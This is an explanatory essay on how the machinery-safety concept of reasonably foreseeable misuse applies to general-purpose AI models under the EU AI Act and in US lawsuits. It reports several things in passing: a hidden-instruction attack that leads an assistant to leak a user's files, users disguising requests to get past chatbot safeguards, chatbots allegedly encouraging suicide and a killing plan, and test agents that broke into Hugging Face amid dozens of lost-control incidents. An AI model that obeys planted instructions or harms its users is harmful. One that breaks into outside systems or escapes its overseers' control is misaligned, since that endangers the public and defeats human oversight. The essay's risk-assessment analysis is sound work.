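# Applying reasonably foreseeable misuse from machinery safety to general-purpose AI models

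## Risk assessment for machines and the nature of general-purpose AI models

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a product safety term for use that a designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, such as an operator reaching into a running machine to clear a jam. Machine designers have to plan for such behaviour as well as for the use described in the manual, through a written process called risk assessment. The term now also appears in European law on artificial intelligence, which covers computer models that write text, produce software and answer questions on almost any subject.

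The routine comes from ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery safety, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), gives designers a vocabulary and a procedure that apply to any machine. It defines a machine as a set of linked parts with a drive system, where at least one part moves and the parts are "joined together for a specific application". The standard covers only harm to people, not damage to property, domestic animals or the environment.

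### The family of standards

ISO sorts machinery standards into three types. A type-A standard gives basic concepts and design principles for all machinery, and ISO 12100 is the only one. A type-B standard covers one aspect of safety, such as noise or safety distances, or one kind of safeguard, such as two-hand controls. These controls run the machine only while the operator keeps both hands on them. A type-C standard gives detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines.

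ISO 12100 is more general than the other standards, but it has no greater authority. Where a type-C standard departs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence. This is practical because the committee behind a type-C standard has already studied the hazards of that machine, and a designer can reuse much of its work. The general procedure in ISO 12100 matters most for a machine, or a feature of one, that no type-C standard covers.

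### The basic terms, on a wood planer

A planer shaves boards flat with moving blades. Occupational Health & Safety's *Company Fined After Poorly Guarded Planer Partially Severs Worker's Fingers* (2026) reports a British prosecution over a planer whose access doors lacked interlocking guards. Investigators found that without these guards, a worker could reach the moving blades.

The blades are the *hazard*, which ISO defines as a "potential source of harm", and they remain one even when the workshop is empty. A *hazardous situation* arises when a person is exposed to at least one hazard, as when the worker opens the door and reaches in while the blades turn. *Harm* is physical injury or damage to health, in this case the worker's partly severed fingers.

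*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Touching the blades of any planer is likely to cause a serious hand injury, so designs differ mainly in the probability of harm. That probability depends on how often people open the door, why they open it, and whether the blades can run while it is open.

An interlocking guard addresses that last point. The blades cannot run until the door is closed, opening the door triggers a stop command, and closing it again does not by itself restart them. If the blades take several seconds to stop, someone moving quickly can still reach them, so a designer may add guard locking, which holds the door shut until the danger has passed. Whoever replaces a blunt blade must still handle a sharp one. The risk that remains after risk reduction measures have been taken is the *residual risk*. ISO distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's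 measures from the risk that remains after everyone's, since the employer can add training, supervision and protective equipment.

### Five steps in a fixed order

Under ISO 12100 the designer takes five actions in sequence. The first four make up risk assessment, and the fifth is risk reduction.

The first step is to determine the limits of the machine. These include its intended use, which is use that follows the information supplied with the machine, and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision from October 2025, specifies what else the limits cover. The designer considers who will use the machine, what training they will have, and who else may come near it, including visiting children. Space limits cover the machine's range of movement and the room people need around it, and time limits cover its expected life and service intervals. The maker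 of a planer, for example, would have to decide whether apprentices will use it, what wood it will take, and whether it may stand outdoors.

The second step is to **identify the hazards and hazardous situations** throughout the machine's life, from transport and installation to scrapping, and in every task that people perform on it. A planer that is safe in production may still injure the person who sets it up. ISO has the designer assume that any hazard present will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures, even if nobody has been hurt so far.

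**3. Estimate the risk.** For each hazard and hazardous situation, the designer judges how severe the harm would probably be and how likely it is. Designers can use numbers where good data exist, but ISO's 2025 draft acknowledges that only a qualitative estimate is possible for many machines. The draft also warns against treating a short or empty accident record as a sign of low risk, and advises designers to put their resources into reducing risk rather than estimating it with absolute precision.

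**4. Evaluate the risk.** The designer decides whether the risk needs further reduction. In the 2010 edition, adequate reduction means at least what the law requires, taking the current state of the art into account. ISO notes that an acceptable design may no longer be justifiable once technology allows an equivalent machine with lower risk.

**5. Eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk.** The designer starts with inherently safe design, then turns to safeguarding and finally to information for use, and repeats the process as often as necessary. The aim is to reduce risk as far as practicable while considering, in ISO's order of priority, safety over the machine's whole life, its ability to do its job, its usability and its cost.

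### The law, and a revision that keeps failing

ISO 12100 is a standard, not a law. The law in the European Union is the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, until Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces it. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Some older summaries give 14 January, the date first printed in the Official Journal. The EU published a correction within days, and IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists it.

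Once the European Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it may presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 carries this presumption under the old Directive. The Commission wanted an updated edition for the new Regulation by 20 January 2026 but had not received one by then.

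CEN, the European standards committee, voted against the first draft of the revised ISO 12100, dated December 2024, and both ISO and CEN voted against the second, dated October 2025, according to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026). Voting on a third draft closed on 15 September 2026. A week later, Certifico (2026), an Italian publisher on technical regulation, still listed the revision as under development and warned that the Regulation could start to apply without a supporting type-A standard. The most likely stopgap is for the Commission to cite the 2010 edition.

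Quotations from ISO 12100 therefore come from the 2010 text unless a draft is named. The third draft, which Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) reproduces in part, defines the most important term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, in exactly the same words as the 2010 text.

One dispute over the evaluation step concerns the drafts' new term "tolerable risk", meaning the level of risk that society, by its present values, accepts in the circumstances, with the law's requirements as the minimum. The European Trade Union Confederation objects, in CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*, that the Regulation does not recognise this notion and refers to residual risk instead. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* summarises a related complaint from the French labour ministry that a new flowchart would let designers use tolerable risk to get round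 the reduction process that the Regulation prescribes. The third draft kept the flowchart unchanged. A designer who works towards tolerable risk may stop at a threshold, which someone has to set, instead of doing what is practicable and then recording the risk that remains.

Machines that contain AI now fall mainly under machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This change affects, for example, a planer with a learning system that detects hands near the blades. The AI Act still covers a general-purpose model offered on its own.

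### What a general-purpose AI model is

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. Familiar examples are the language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers and the software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Its developer adjusts the numbers by training the model on large amounts of text and other data. The same model can translate a letter, find a fault in a program and explain a blood test, although nobody built a separate part for each task. People in the field call a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time a *frontier model*.

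Most people can use a model only after a company has built it into an AI *system* by adding at least an interface, and usually also standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and connections to tools such as a web browser or an email account. The same model can be used in a homework tutor and in an agent that edits a bank's software. These additions change the risk considerably, because a model that can only return text has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can send messages or run commands. A model's rough counterpart in machinery law is "partly completed machinery", the Directive's term for an assembly, such as a drive system, that cannot perform a specific application by itself.

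The AI Act divides responsibility between two main roles. The *provider* develops a model or system and places it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it under its own authority. For example, one company might train a model and sell access to it, a second might build a tutoring system on that model and sell it to schools, and a school might have its pupils use it. The first company is the provider of the model, the second is the provider of the system, and the school is the deployer. One firm can hold several roles, as when a developer runs its own chat assistant. Someone who uses a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so a large share of chat assistant users hold neither role. Responsibility is also spread in machinery safety, where the "designer" in ISO's 2025 draft can be the manufacturer, an integrator, a supplier, or even a user who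 makes modifications relevant to safety.

Since 2 December 2026, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented has placed different duties on providers and deployers. According to the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a provider breaks the rule by marketing a system intended to generate such material, or a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards when such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The provider therefore has to anticipate other people's conduct, as the machine designer does in step one.

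### Open-ended uses, adversaries and changing capabilities

Three properties set general-purpose models apart from a planer, and each bears on the five steps.

General-purpose AI models have open-ended uses. A planer planes wood, and its manual can describe that use in a few pages. The provider of a general-purpose model usually publishes a *usage policy*, rules on what people may and may not use the model for, but no document lists everything people will ask of it. Customers are the first to discover many of its uses.

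Some people who use these models are also deliberate adversaries. A worker who reaches into a planer wants to finish the job without injury, and is usually the one who gets hurt. Someone who asks a model for help with fraud or with breaking into a computer network intends to harm others, and may keep rewording the request until a safeguard fails. Machinery designers have begun to face such adversaries too, through networked controls. ISO's 2025 draft has designers consider cyber threats that could affect safety, but it treats a security breach as a possible trigger for a hazardous event, not as a new hazard. It also excludes illegal misuse of a machine from the risk assessment.

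Finally, a general-purpose model's capabilities can change between versions, whereas a planer does the same job even as its parts wear and are replaced. Providers release new versions often, sometimes within months of the last, and a new version may be able to do things its predecessor could not. Developers discover some of these abilities only by testing the finished model. A deployer can also extend what an unchanged model does by connecting it to new tools. ISO's drafts touch on this sort of change in machines, with new passages on remote software updates and on AI whose behaviour evolves in use. IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software to machine builders, expects the drafts to disappoint readers who hope for specific guidance on cybersecurity and AI.

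## The line between foreseeable misuse and abuse

When designers set the limits of a machine, they include reasonably foreseeable misuse but not every possible misuse. Any misuse they leave out gets no hazard entry, risk estimate or safeguard. ISO, the European Commission, the European standards bodies and the drafters of the AI Act have each described where the boundary lies. Their descriptions differ by only a few words, but for general-purpose AI models those differences determine whether criminal use counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

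### The definition, phrase by phrase

ISO defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a machine "in a way not intended by the designer" that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour".

*Use of a machine* is something a person does with it, so a bearing seizing is a malfunction rather than misuse. The European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024) counts as operators not only the people who run a machine in production but also those who install, clean, repair or move it.

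*Not intended by the designer* refers to the designer's intention, not the user's. A person can misuse a machine on purpose or by accident, and the term "misuse" does not imply blame. The Machinery Directive instead uses the phrase "not intended in the instructions for use", which gives an inspector a document to check.

The phrase *can result from* sets no minimum frequency. A misuse that one operator in a thousand would commit still qualifies as reasonably foreseeable if the designer can predict it. The designer considers how often it happens later, when estimating the risk.

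Most disputes concern the phrase *readily predictable human behaviour*. According to section 172 of the Commission's guide, no maker can take account of all possible misuse, but some misuse, intentional or not, is predictable from past use of the same or similar machinery, accident investigations and knowledge of how people behave. Its examples are using a crane without putting out its stabilisers, driving an earthmoving truck in hot weather with the door open, and two people working a press built for one.

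All three are easy to understand from the user's side. The driver is hot and may not realise that the open door defeats the cab's air filtering and noise control. With the press, a small departure can undo a safeguard. If it has two-hand controls, they protect only the person holding them, so a helper's hands are free to enter the press as it closes.

Neither ISO nor the Directive gives a numerical threshold for "readily". The word excludes misuse that is merely conceivable, but the designer has to judge what else to exclude and be able to defend that judgement.

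### Four classes of use

The fullest attempt to mark out the neighbouring territory is CEN and CENELEC's *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021). CENELEC is CEN's counterpart for electrical products. The two bodies wrote the document for standards writers because European laws use at least five different phrases for foreseeable use. It is guidance and binds nobody. It distinguishes four classes:

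- Intended use follows the information that the manufacturer provides. This includes labels, advertising and sales statements as well as the manual, so a maker whose brochure shows a planer at work in the rain can hardly call outdoor use a misuse.
- Other expected use does not appear in that information but is not misuse either. Makers of medical devices, for example, speak of "normal use", which takes in maintenance as well as the device's medical purpose.
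- Reasonably foreseeable misuse goes against the information, but the maker could anticipate it from common knowledge of the product and from "lawful and readily predictable human behavior".
- Abuse is use that the maker could not reasonably anticipate, or that the user fully knows to be unlawful.

*Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, divides the field differently. It treats "expected use" as what the Directive calls foreseeable misuse. CEN and CENELEC let each standards committee decide, within the law, whether its standard covers foreseeable misuse, but KAN thinks standards should cover it.

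ISO's definition does not contain the word "lawful". CEN and CENELEC add a test of good faith. Under this test, a person may deliberately depart from the instructions but must not intend to use the product unlawfully. Abuse is use in bad faith, and manufacturers need not consider it except in some areas, such as security.

The tests of lawfulness and good faith usually, but not always, give the same answer. Suppose a farmer drives a loader on a public road without the lights that the law requires. This is unlawful, so it falls outside the wording for foreseeable misuse. But it is not abuse either, because the farmer does not know the rule and the maker could easily have predicted the behaviour. The good-faith test sensibly classifies it as foreseeable misuse.

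A worker who removes a guard to keep a production line moving is harder to classify. In Great Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes it an offence to interfere intentionally with safety equipment. On a literal reading of CEN and CENELEC's guidance, a worker who knows this and removes the guard anyway has committed abuse. Yet the European Commission tells makers to give particular attention to what may lead people to remove or disable guards. If every breach of a safety rule counted as abuse, designers could ignore one of the most common ways people get hurt. The lawfulness test works only if it concerns the purpose of the use, and this worker's purpose, planing boards, is lawful.

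### Eight cases

The table sorts four machine cases and four AI cases on that understanding.

| Class | Machine case | AI case | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A crew lifts a load within the crane's rated limit, with the stabilisers out | A tenant drafts a letter to a landlord with a chat assistant | The maker describes or advertises this use |
| Other expected use | A crew washes the crane before moving it, which the manual does not mention | A programmer translates a colleague's note with a coding assistant | The maker is silent, but nobody would call it misuse |
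| Foreseeable misuse | A crew lifts without putting out the stabilisers | A patient comes off a medicine on a schedule from a chat assistant, against the provider's terms | The user acts in good faith and the maker can predict it |
| Abuse | Thieves pull a cash machine out of a wall with a stolen excavator | A user asks a chat assistant for a plan to commit murder | The user knows that the purpose is unlawful |

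Abuse can be predictable. Thieves in Northern Ireland used excavators to steal several cash machines in 2019, and any excavator maker can expect more such thefts. They are still abuse, because the definition covers any use that is either unpredictable or knowingly unlawful.

The medicine case resembles a lawsuit reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT produced a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Nothing suggests she acted in bad faith. Whether such reliance counts as misuse depends on what the provider has told its users. It is misuse if the terms warn against relying on answers for treatment, but an advertisement showing people managing their prescriptions with the assistant would move it towards intended use.

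Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him. Asking for such a plan is abuse of the product, but the suit also concerns earlier conversations in which she allegedly came to believe that he was abusive. Unlike a crane, a chat assistant can affect what its user believes about other people, so it may have helped to produce the behaviour that its provider has to predict. The provider therefore cannot assume that a user's bad faith always originates outside the product.

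### Crimes against a machine and crimes committed with it

In its October 2025 draft, ISO leaves illegal misuse out of the risk assessment but has designers consider cyber threats that could affect safety. These two rules seem to conflict, since breaking into a control system is illegal.

The draft can consistently include attacks on a machine's control system and leave out the cash machine thefts if these are different kinds of crime. ISO defines cybersecurity as the protection of a machine's control system against access or attack that can lead to a hazardous situation. Such an attacker tampers with the machine, which can hurt the people beside it. The cash machine thieves use the excavator to dig and pull as its maker designed it to, without tampering with it, and the bank suffers the loss.

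AI systems face both kinds of crime. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page so that an assistant reading the page sends its user's private files to a stranger. This is close to ISO's cyber threat, although the harm is not physical. Someone who asks a model to write software for breaking into a hospital's network is like the excavator thief, because the model is working as built. ISO's exception for cyber threats does not bring such requests into the assessment, even though much of the worry about frontier models concerns them.

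### The AI Act's definition

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies.

The EU AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse refers to interaction with other systems, which ISO's definition does not. Suppose a hospital uses one company's system to summarise notes for its doctors, and another company's billing agent starts treating the summaries as confirmed diagnoses. Nobody in the hospital has done anything unusual with the summarising system. A machinery designer could count the decision to connect the two systems as human behaviour, but the Act covers the interaction directly, including when an AI agent connects itself to the system.

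The Act also differs from ISO and the Machinery Directive in requiring only that behaviour be "reasonably foreseeable", rather than "readily predictable". It is debatable whether the Act's wording covers malicious use.

The first argument for including malicious use is textual. Crime is human behaviour, much of it is foreseeable, and Article 3(13) does not require use to be lawful or in good faith. EU lawmakers also apply the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" to deliberate wrongdoing elsewhere. The new Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". The new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material likewise requires providers to foresee what criminals will do with their systems.

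The argument against counting deliberate crime as foreseeable misuse draws on the rest of the Act. Recital 65, which explains the risk management duty for high-risk systems, uses the machinery-safety phrase "readily predictable human behaviour". Article 15 deals with attackers separately, under cybersecurity. Recital 65 also does not require providers to give a system additional training to address foreseeable misuse. If foreseeable misuse included deliberate crime, the Act would cover people who ask for dangerous help without requiring providers to train models to refuse them, which is one of the main defences.

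The example of a system that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, favours including malicious use. Suppose a manager who knows that age discrimination is illegal sets the system to reject everyone over fifty. Under CEN and CENELEC's tests this is abuse, so the provider could ignore it. The provider would then have to plan for managers who discriminate through carelessness but not for those who do it on purpose, which makes little sense in a law meant to protect fundamental rights. Recital 65 does not require that result, because "readily predictable" does not mean "lawful", a word that CEN and CENELEC added in a non-binding document.

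The definition in Article 3(13) applies to AI systems, and the duties that use it fall mainly on providers of high-risk systems. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and recital 110 lists intentional misuse among the risks of those models. The provider of a frontier model therefore still has to address intentional misuse, even if Article 3(13) does not cover it.

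### What is left to security engineering

The strict machinery concept leaves a large gap. People who seek a model's help with a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a mass fraud know they are acting unlawfully, so a provider could follow ISO's draft exactly and complete the assessment without listing any of these misuses.

The provider would still have plenty to assess, because the machinery concept covers users who rely on bad medical advice, pupils who have a model do their homework and office workers who paste customers' records into a chat window. In the epilepsy claim, good-faith misuse was allegedly fatal. But a risk assessment that omits deliberate crime leaves out much of what governments and developers fear most from these models.

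CEN and CENELEC name security as an area where abuse does need attention. Security engineers begin with threat modelling, which means describing who might cause harm deliberately, by what route and with what resources. They also have to allow for how an adversary will react to each safeguard. A crane crew that skips the stabilisers today will probably skip them for the same reasons next year, so past behaviour is a good guide. But a fraudster whose request fails will try another wording, so the record of old attempts soon loses some of its value.

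Some cases fall between safety and security. A person in distress may use an attacker's methods, such as hiding the purpose of a question, without criminal intent or a wish to hurt anyone else. If the safety team considers only good-faith users and the security team considers only criminals, nobody may plan for this person. A case of this kind has become the best-known American test of the misuse defence for a chat assistant.

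### Foreseeable misuse in product liability

American product liability law has long held makers responsible for more than intended use. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a leading California decision, an inexperienced man was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a building site. When the load began to fall, he jumped off the loader and the lumber hit him. The trial judge had told the jury to judge the loader's design by its intended use. The Supreme Court of California held that the jury should also have considered reasonably foreseeable use, which could include use by a beginner.

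Misuse can still be a defence, but under California's model jury instructions the defendant has to prove that the misuse was too extraordinary for it to have reasonably foreseen. A jury can count less extraordinary misuse towards the user's share of fault. The courts apply no general rule that unlawful conduct falls outside a maker's responsibility. A third person's crime may break the causal link between a defect and an injury, but generally not if the maker should have guarded against that crime.

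### The Raine case

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coaxed him into it. OpenAI responded in November that if the harm had any single cause, it was the way he had used the chatbot. In the filing, which Futurism quotes, OpenAI called this misuse and also "unauthorized", "unintended", "unforeseeable" and "improper" use.

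OpenAI says in a filing that Raine broke its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, repeatedly disguising his intentions to get past warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI also says in the filing that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it.

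The family disputes this account. Their complaint, quoted in *Raine v. OpenAI AI Product Liability Lawsuit*, an analysis by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, calls the death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices" and denies that it was an unforeseeable accident or that the user caused it by breaking the safeguards.

In machinery safety, most of the terms on OpenAI's list do little to limit the maker's responsibility, because all misuse is unintended by the maker and most of it is unauthorised, including operating the crane without its stabilisers. Only "unforeseeable" would take the conduct out of the maker's responsibility, and it is the hardest term on the list to defend, because a company that builds filters for conversations about suicide has foreseen that suicidal people will use its product. The hundred or more referrals support OpenAI's claim that it tried to help, but they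 also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger.

The conduct also does not fit the usual idea of abuse, because Raine was a minor in distress with no criminal purpose. CEN and CENELEC ask makers to consider all types of users, including vulnerable people, when judging what is foreseeable, and ISO's 2025 draft lists psychological stress and the behaviour of children among its examples. The best argument for OpenAI is that he knowingly got round the safeguards many times. That is relevant to how to share the fault and whether the safeguards were reasonable, but it does not show that nobody could have predicted his conduct.

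No ruling on the misuse defence has emerged so far. California's courts have combined the case with others over GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in a single proceeding in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs. The proceeding was still at an early stage in August, when a judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

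In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead without deciding whether a chatbot is a "product". The parties then settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. If courts decide that a chatbot is not a product, the product liability rule on foreseeable misuse will not apply to it directly, and plaintiffs will have to rely on negligence and other grounds.

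### How specific the foresight must be

The outcome of such cases can depend on how narrowly a court describes the event. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the company could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn.

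A machine designer has to foresee types of behaviour and harm, but never knows which operator will reach into the press or on what day. The argument about knowledge is therefore plausible only for this one man's plan. It is easy to predict that someone will discuss a planned attack with a chat assistant used by many millions of people. This does not mean that the provider could have recognised this attack in time or was legally obliged to warn anyone, which are questions about what the safeguards could achieve.

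### California's suit of November 2026

States have also begun to sue. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California followed on 16 November with a suit over a July incident in which OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

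Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares, by the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The suit does not rest on product liability. California wants the court to make the defendants end the practices and surrender any profits from them, and to make each defendant pay 2,500 dollars for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The case has barely begun, and the allegations are unproven.

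In this case, OpenAI cannot blame a customer, because the agents were running in its own evaluations. The event also falls outside ISO's definition of misuse, which depends on human behaviour. Foreseeability still matters, because the state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs. The state says the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, and that it had made only 27 of them public.

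In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This has some merit as an argument for equal treatment, but it helps the state on foreseeability, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every major lab has identified.

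### How an incident makes the next one foreseeable

Makers can foresee more as experience accumulates, and the machinery texts reflect this. The European Commission includes accident investigations and past use of similar machinery among the grounds for prediction, so an accident on one company's press is evidence for every company that makes such presses. ISO's 2025 draft adds incidents that harmed nobody, and requires designers to update their information when the design develops or the machine needs modification.

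The Commission takes the same view of the state of the art, meaning the best protection available at reasonable cost. A maker can take account only of what exists when it builds the machine. If it keeps producing the same design after better protection appears, it has to upgrade the design, but is given time to do so. Most providers of general-purpose models have less excuse for delay than a planer maker whose machines have left the factory. A provider can change the safeguards for every user at once if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

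The defence that nobody could have expected a misuse weakens sharply once that kind of misuse has become public, as the Raine case shows. OpenAI's own filing describes a user who repeatedly disguised his intentions and got past the warnings, and any company that offers a chat assistant can now read that description. If another teenager does the same thing next year with a different company's model, that company will find it very hard to call the conduct unforeseeable.

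Whether an earlier incident makes a later one foreseeable depends on what counts as the same kind of event. If the two had to match in every detail, no incident would make another foreseeable, while a category as broad as "people harm themselves" would make every death foreseeable. ISO's conditions for comparing the risks of two machines suggest a standard between these extremes. The machines' intended use, foreseeable misuse, design, hazards and conditions of use must all be comparable. Band saws for meat and wood look alike, for example, but ISO still has the designer assess the risks of each material separately. For a chat assistant, a reasonable version would compare what the user was trying to do, how the request got past the safeguards, and what harm followed.

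Official warnings have a similar effect. In August 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and warned that similar conduct could pose serious risks to the public, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If a similar incident occurs, the letter will be obvious evidence that it was foreseeable.

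The foreseeability test largely removes any advantage a company might gain by not recording near misses, since those records could later show what it knew. CEN and CENELEC ask what the maker could know or anticipate, whether or not it actually did, and ISO's draft does not let a designer infer low risk from an empty accident record.

Under the lawfulness test, criminal use remains abuse however predictable it becomes. Even after a hundred thefts of cash machines by excavator, CEN and CENELEC's guidance would still class the next one as abuse, which the excavator's designer may ignore. An AI provider that adopted this rule unchanged would never have to include a fraud in its risk assessment, even if it saw criminals use its model for that fraud every week.

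## Setting limits for a product without a single intended use

Misuse is a departure from an intended use, so a designer has to decide what a product is for before listing the ways people will misuse it. Machine designers do this when they set a machine's limits. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use to start from, and lawmakers, providers and their critics disagree about what to start from instead.

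### A work platform is not a crane

In section 171 of its machinery guide, the European Commission explains that machinery is not necessarily safe for every possible use. Its example is a mobile elevating work platform, which lifts people in a basket so that they can work at height. The maker has usually not designed it to work safely as a crane, for instance to hoist a steel beam to a roof, just as the maker of a metalworking machine has usually not designed it for wood. The maker therefore has to specify the intended uses and base the risk assessment and design on them.

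When safety depends on a quantity, the maker must also give a precise limit. The guide's examples include the maximum load of a lifting machine, the steepest slope on which a mobile machine stays stable, the highest wind speed for outdoor use and the largest workpiece a machine tool can take.

A simplified calculation shows where such a number comes from. Suppose a platform weighs 2,000 kilograms, and its weight acts 0.8 metres inside the line about which it would tip. The basket hangs 4 metres outside that line. The platform tips when

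load × 4 m > 2,000 kg × 0.8 m,

which means at any load above 400 kilograms. The designer would set the permitted load well below that. On a slope the platform's weight acts closer to the tipping line, and wind adds a sideways push, so the load limit is valid only together with limits on slope, wind and reach. A crew that respects the maximum load on too steep a hillside is still outside the limits.

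Other limits concern people and places. The guide defines a danger zone as any area in or around a machine where someone's health or safety is at risk. For a moving blade, this is the space close to the blade, but for noise or flying debris it can include the street and nearby buildings. The maker has to consider everyone who may be in that zone, including people who have nothing to do with the machine. If consumers will use the machine, the maker must also assume they have no special training.

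### What the later steps take from the limits

The limits first determine which legal requirements apply. Under the Machinery Directive, a work platform and a hand-held circular saw for wood both have to meet the general requirements. The platform also has to meet those for mobile machines, lifting and lifting people, and the saw has to meet those for woodworking and other special categories.

The limits also affect which hazards the maker lists. A platform that carries two people with hand tools can tip over or drop someone. If it also hoists beams, the hazards include the swinging load, which endangers anyone standing under it. A maker who can predict that builders will hoist beams has to include that use in the assessment as foreseeable misuse, even though the manual forbids it.

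A designer can estimate the probability of tipping only for a specified load, slope and wind, and a judgement that the risk is low enough applies only under those conditions. The designer also needs these figures for the protective measures, since a device that blocks overloading has to trip at a particular load. If the maker gets the limits wrong, the later steps can give the wrong answer even when done carefully.

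### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act's counterpart to intended use is the *intended purpose*. Article 3(12), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it as the use the provider intends for the system in a particular setting and conditions. The evidence for it is the instructions, the technical documentation and the provider's advertising and sales statements.

Specifying a product's use and testing it for that use works well for a narrow system. The provider of software that ranks job applications could specify that it handles applications in French for warehouse jobs, and then test it on those. The provider of a chat assistant could test it on the same applications, as well as on tenancy law, chemistry homework and several thousand other subjects, and would still not cover everything its customers ask.

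Some machines also have no fixed application. An industrial robot arm has no particular job until an integrator fits it with a gripper or a welding torch and installs it in a production line. The integrator then sets the limits for the whole installation. AI developers can divide the work in the same way when a second company builds a specialised product on a general model. A tutoring company, for example, can specify that its system teaches mathematics to pupils aged twelve to sixteen and does not grade them. But when the developer sells a general assistant directly to the public, there is no integrator to narrow its use.

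### Duties for systems and duties for models

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). A company that offers a chat assistant built on its own frontier model may therefore have two sets of duties, one for the assistant and one for the model.

The first set applies to high-risk systems, which are mostly those intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act or as safety components of regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and credit scoring as examples. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process. According to the Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose, then estimate and evaluate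 the risks of both that use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The next step in Article 9 is narrower than its counterpart in machinery law. It requires measures against the risks identified under the first point, which mentions only the intended purpose. On a literal reading, the provider must evaluate the risks of misuse, but this step does not explicitly require measures against a risk that arises only through misuse, so it matters a good deal where the intended purpose ends.

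The second set of duties applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Despite the similar wording, this test differs from reasonably foreseeable misuse because the provider has to foresee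 effects, whether they come from intended use, careless use or crime. The provider can therefore apply it without first deciding what the model is for.

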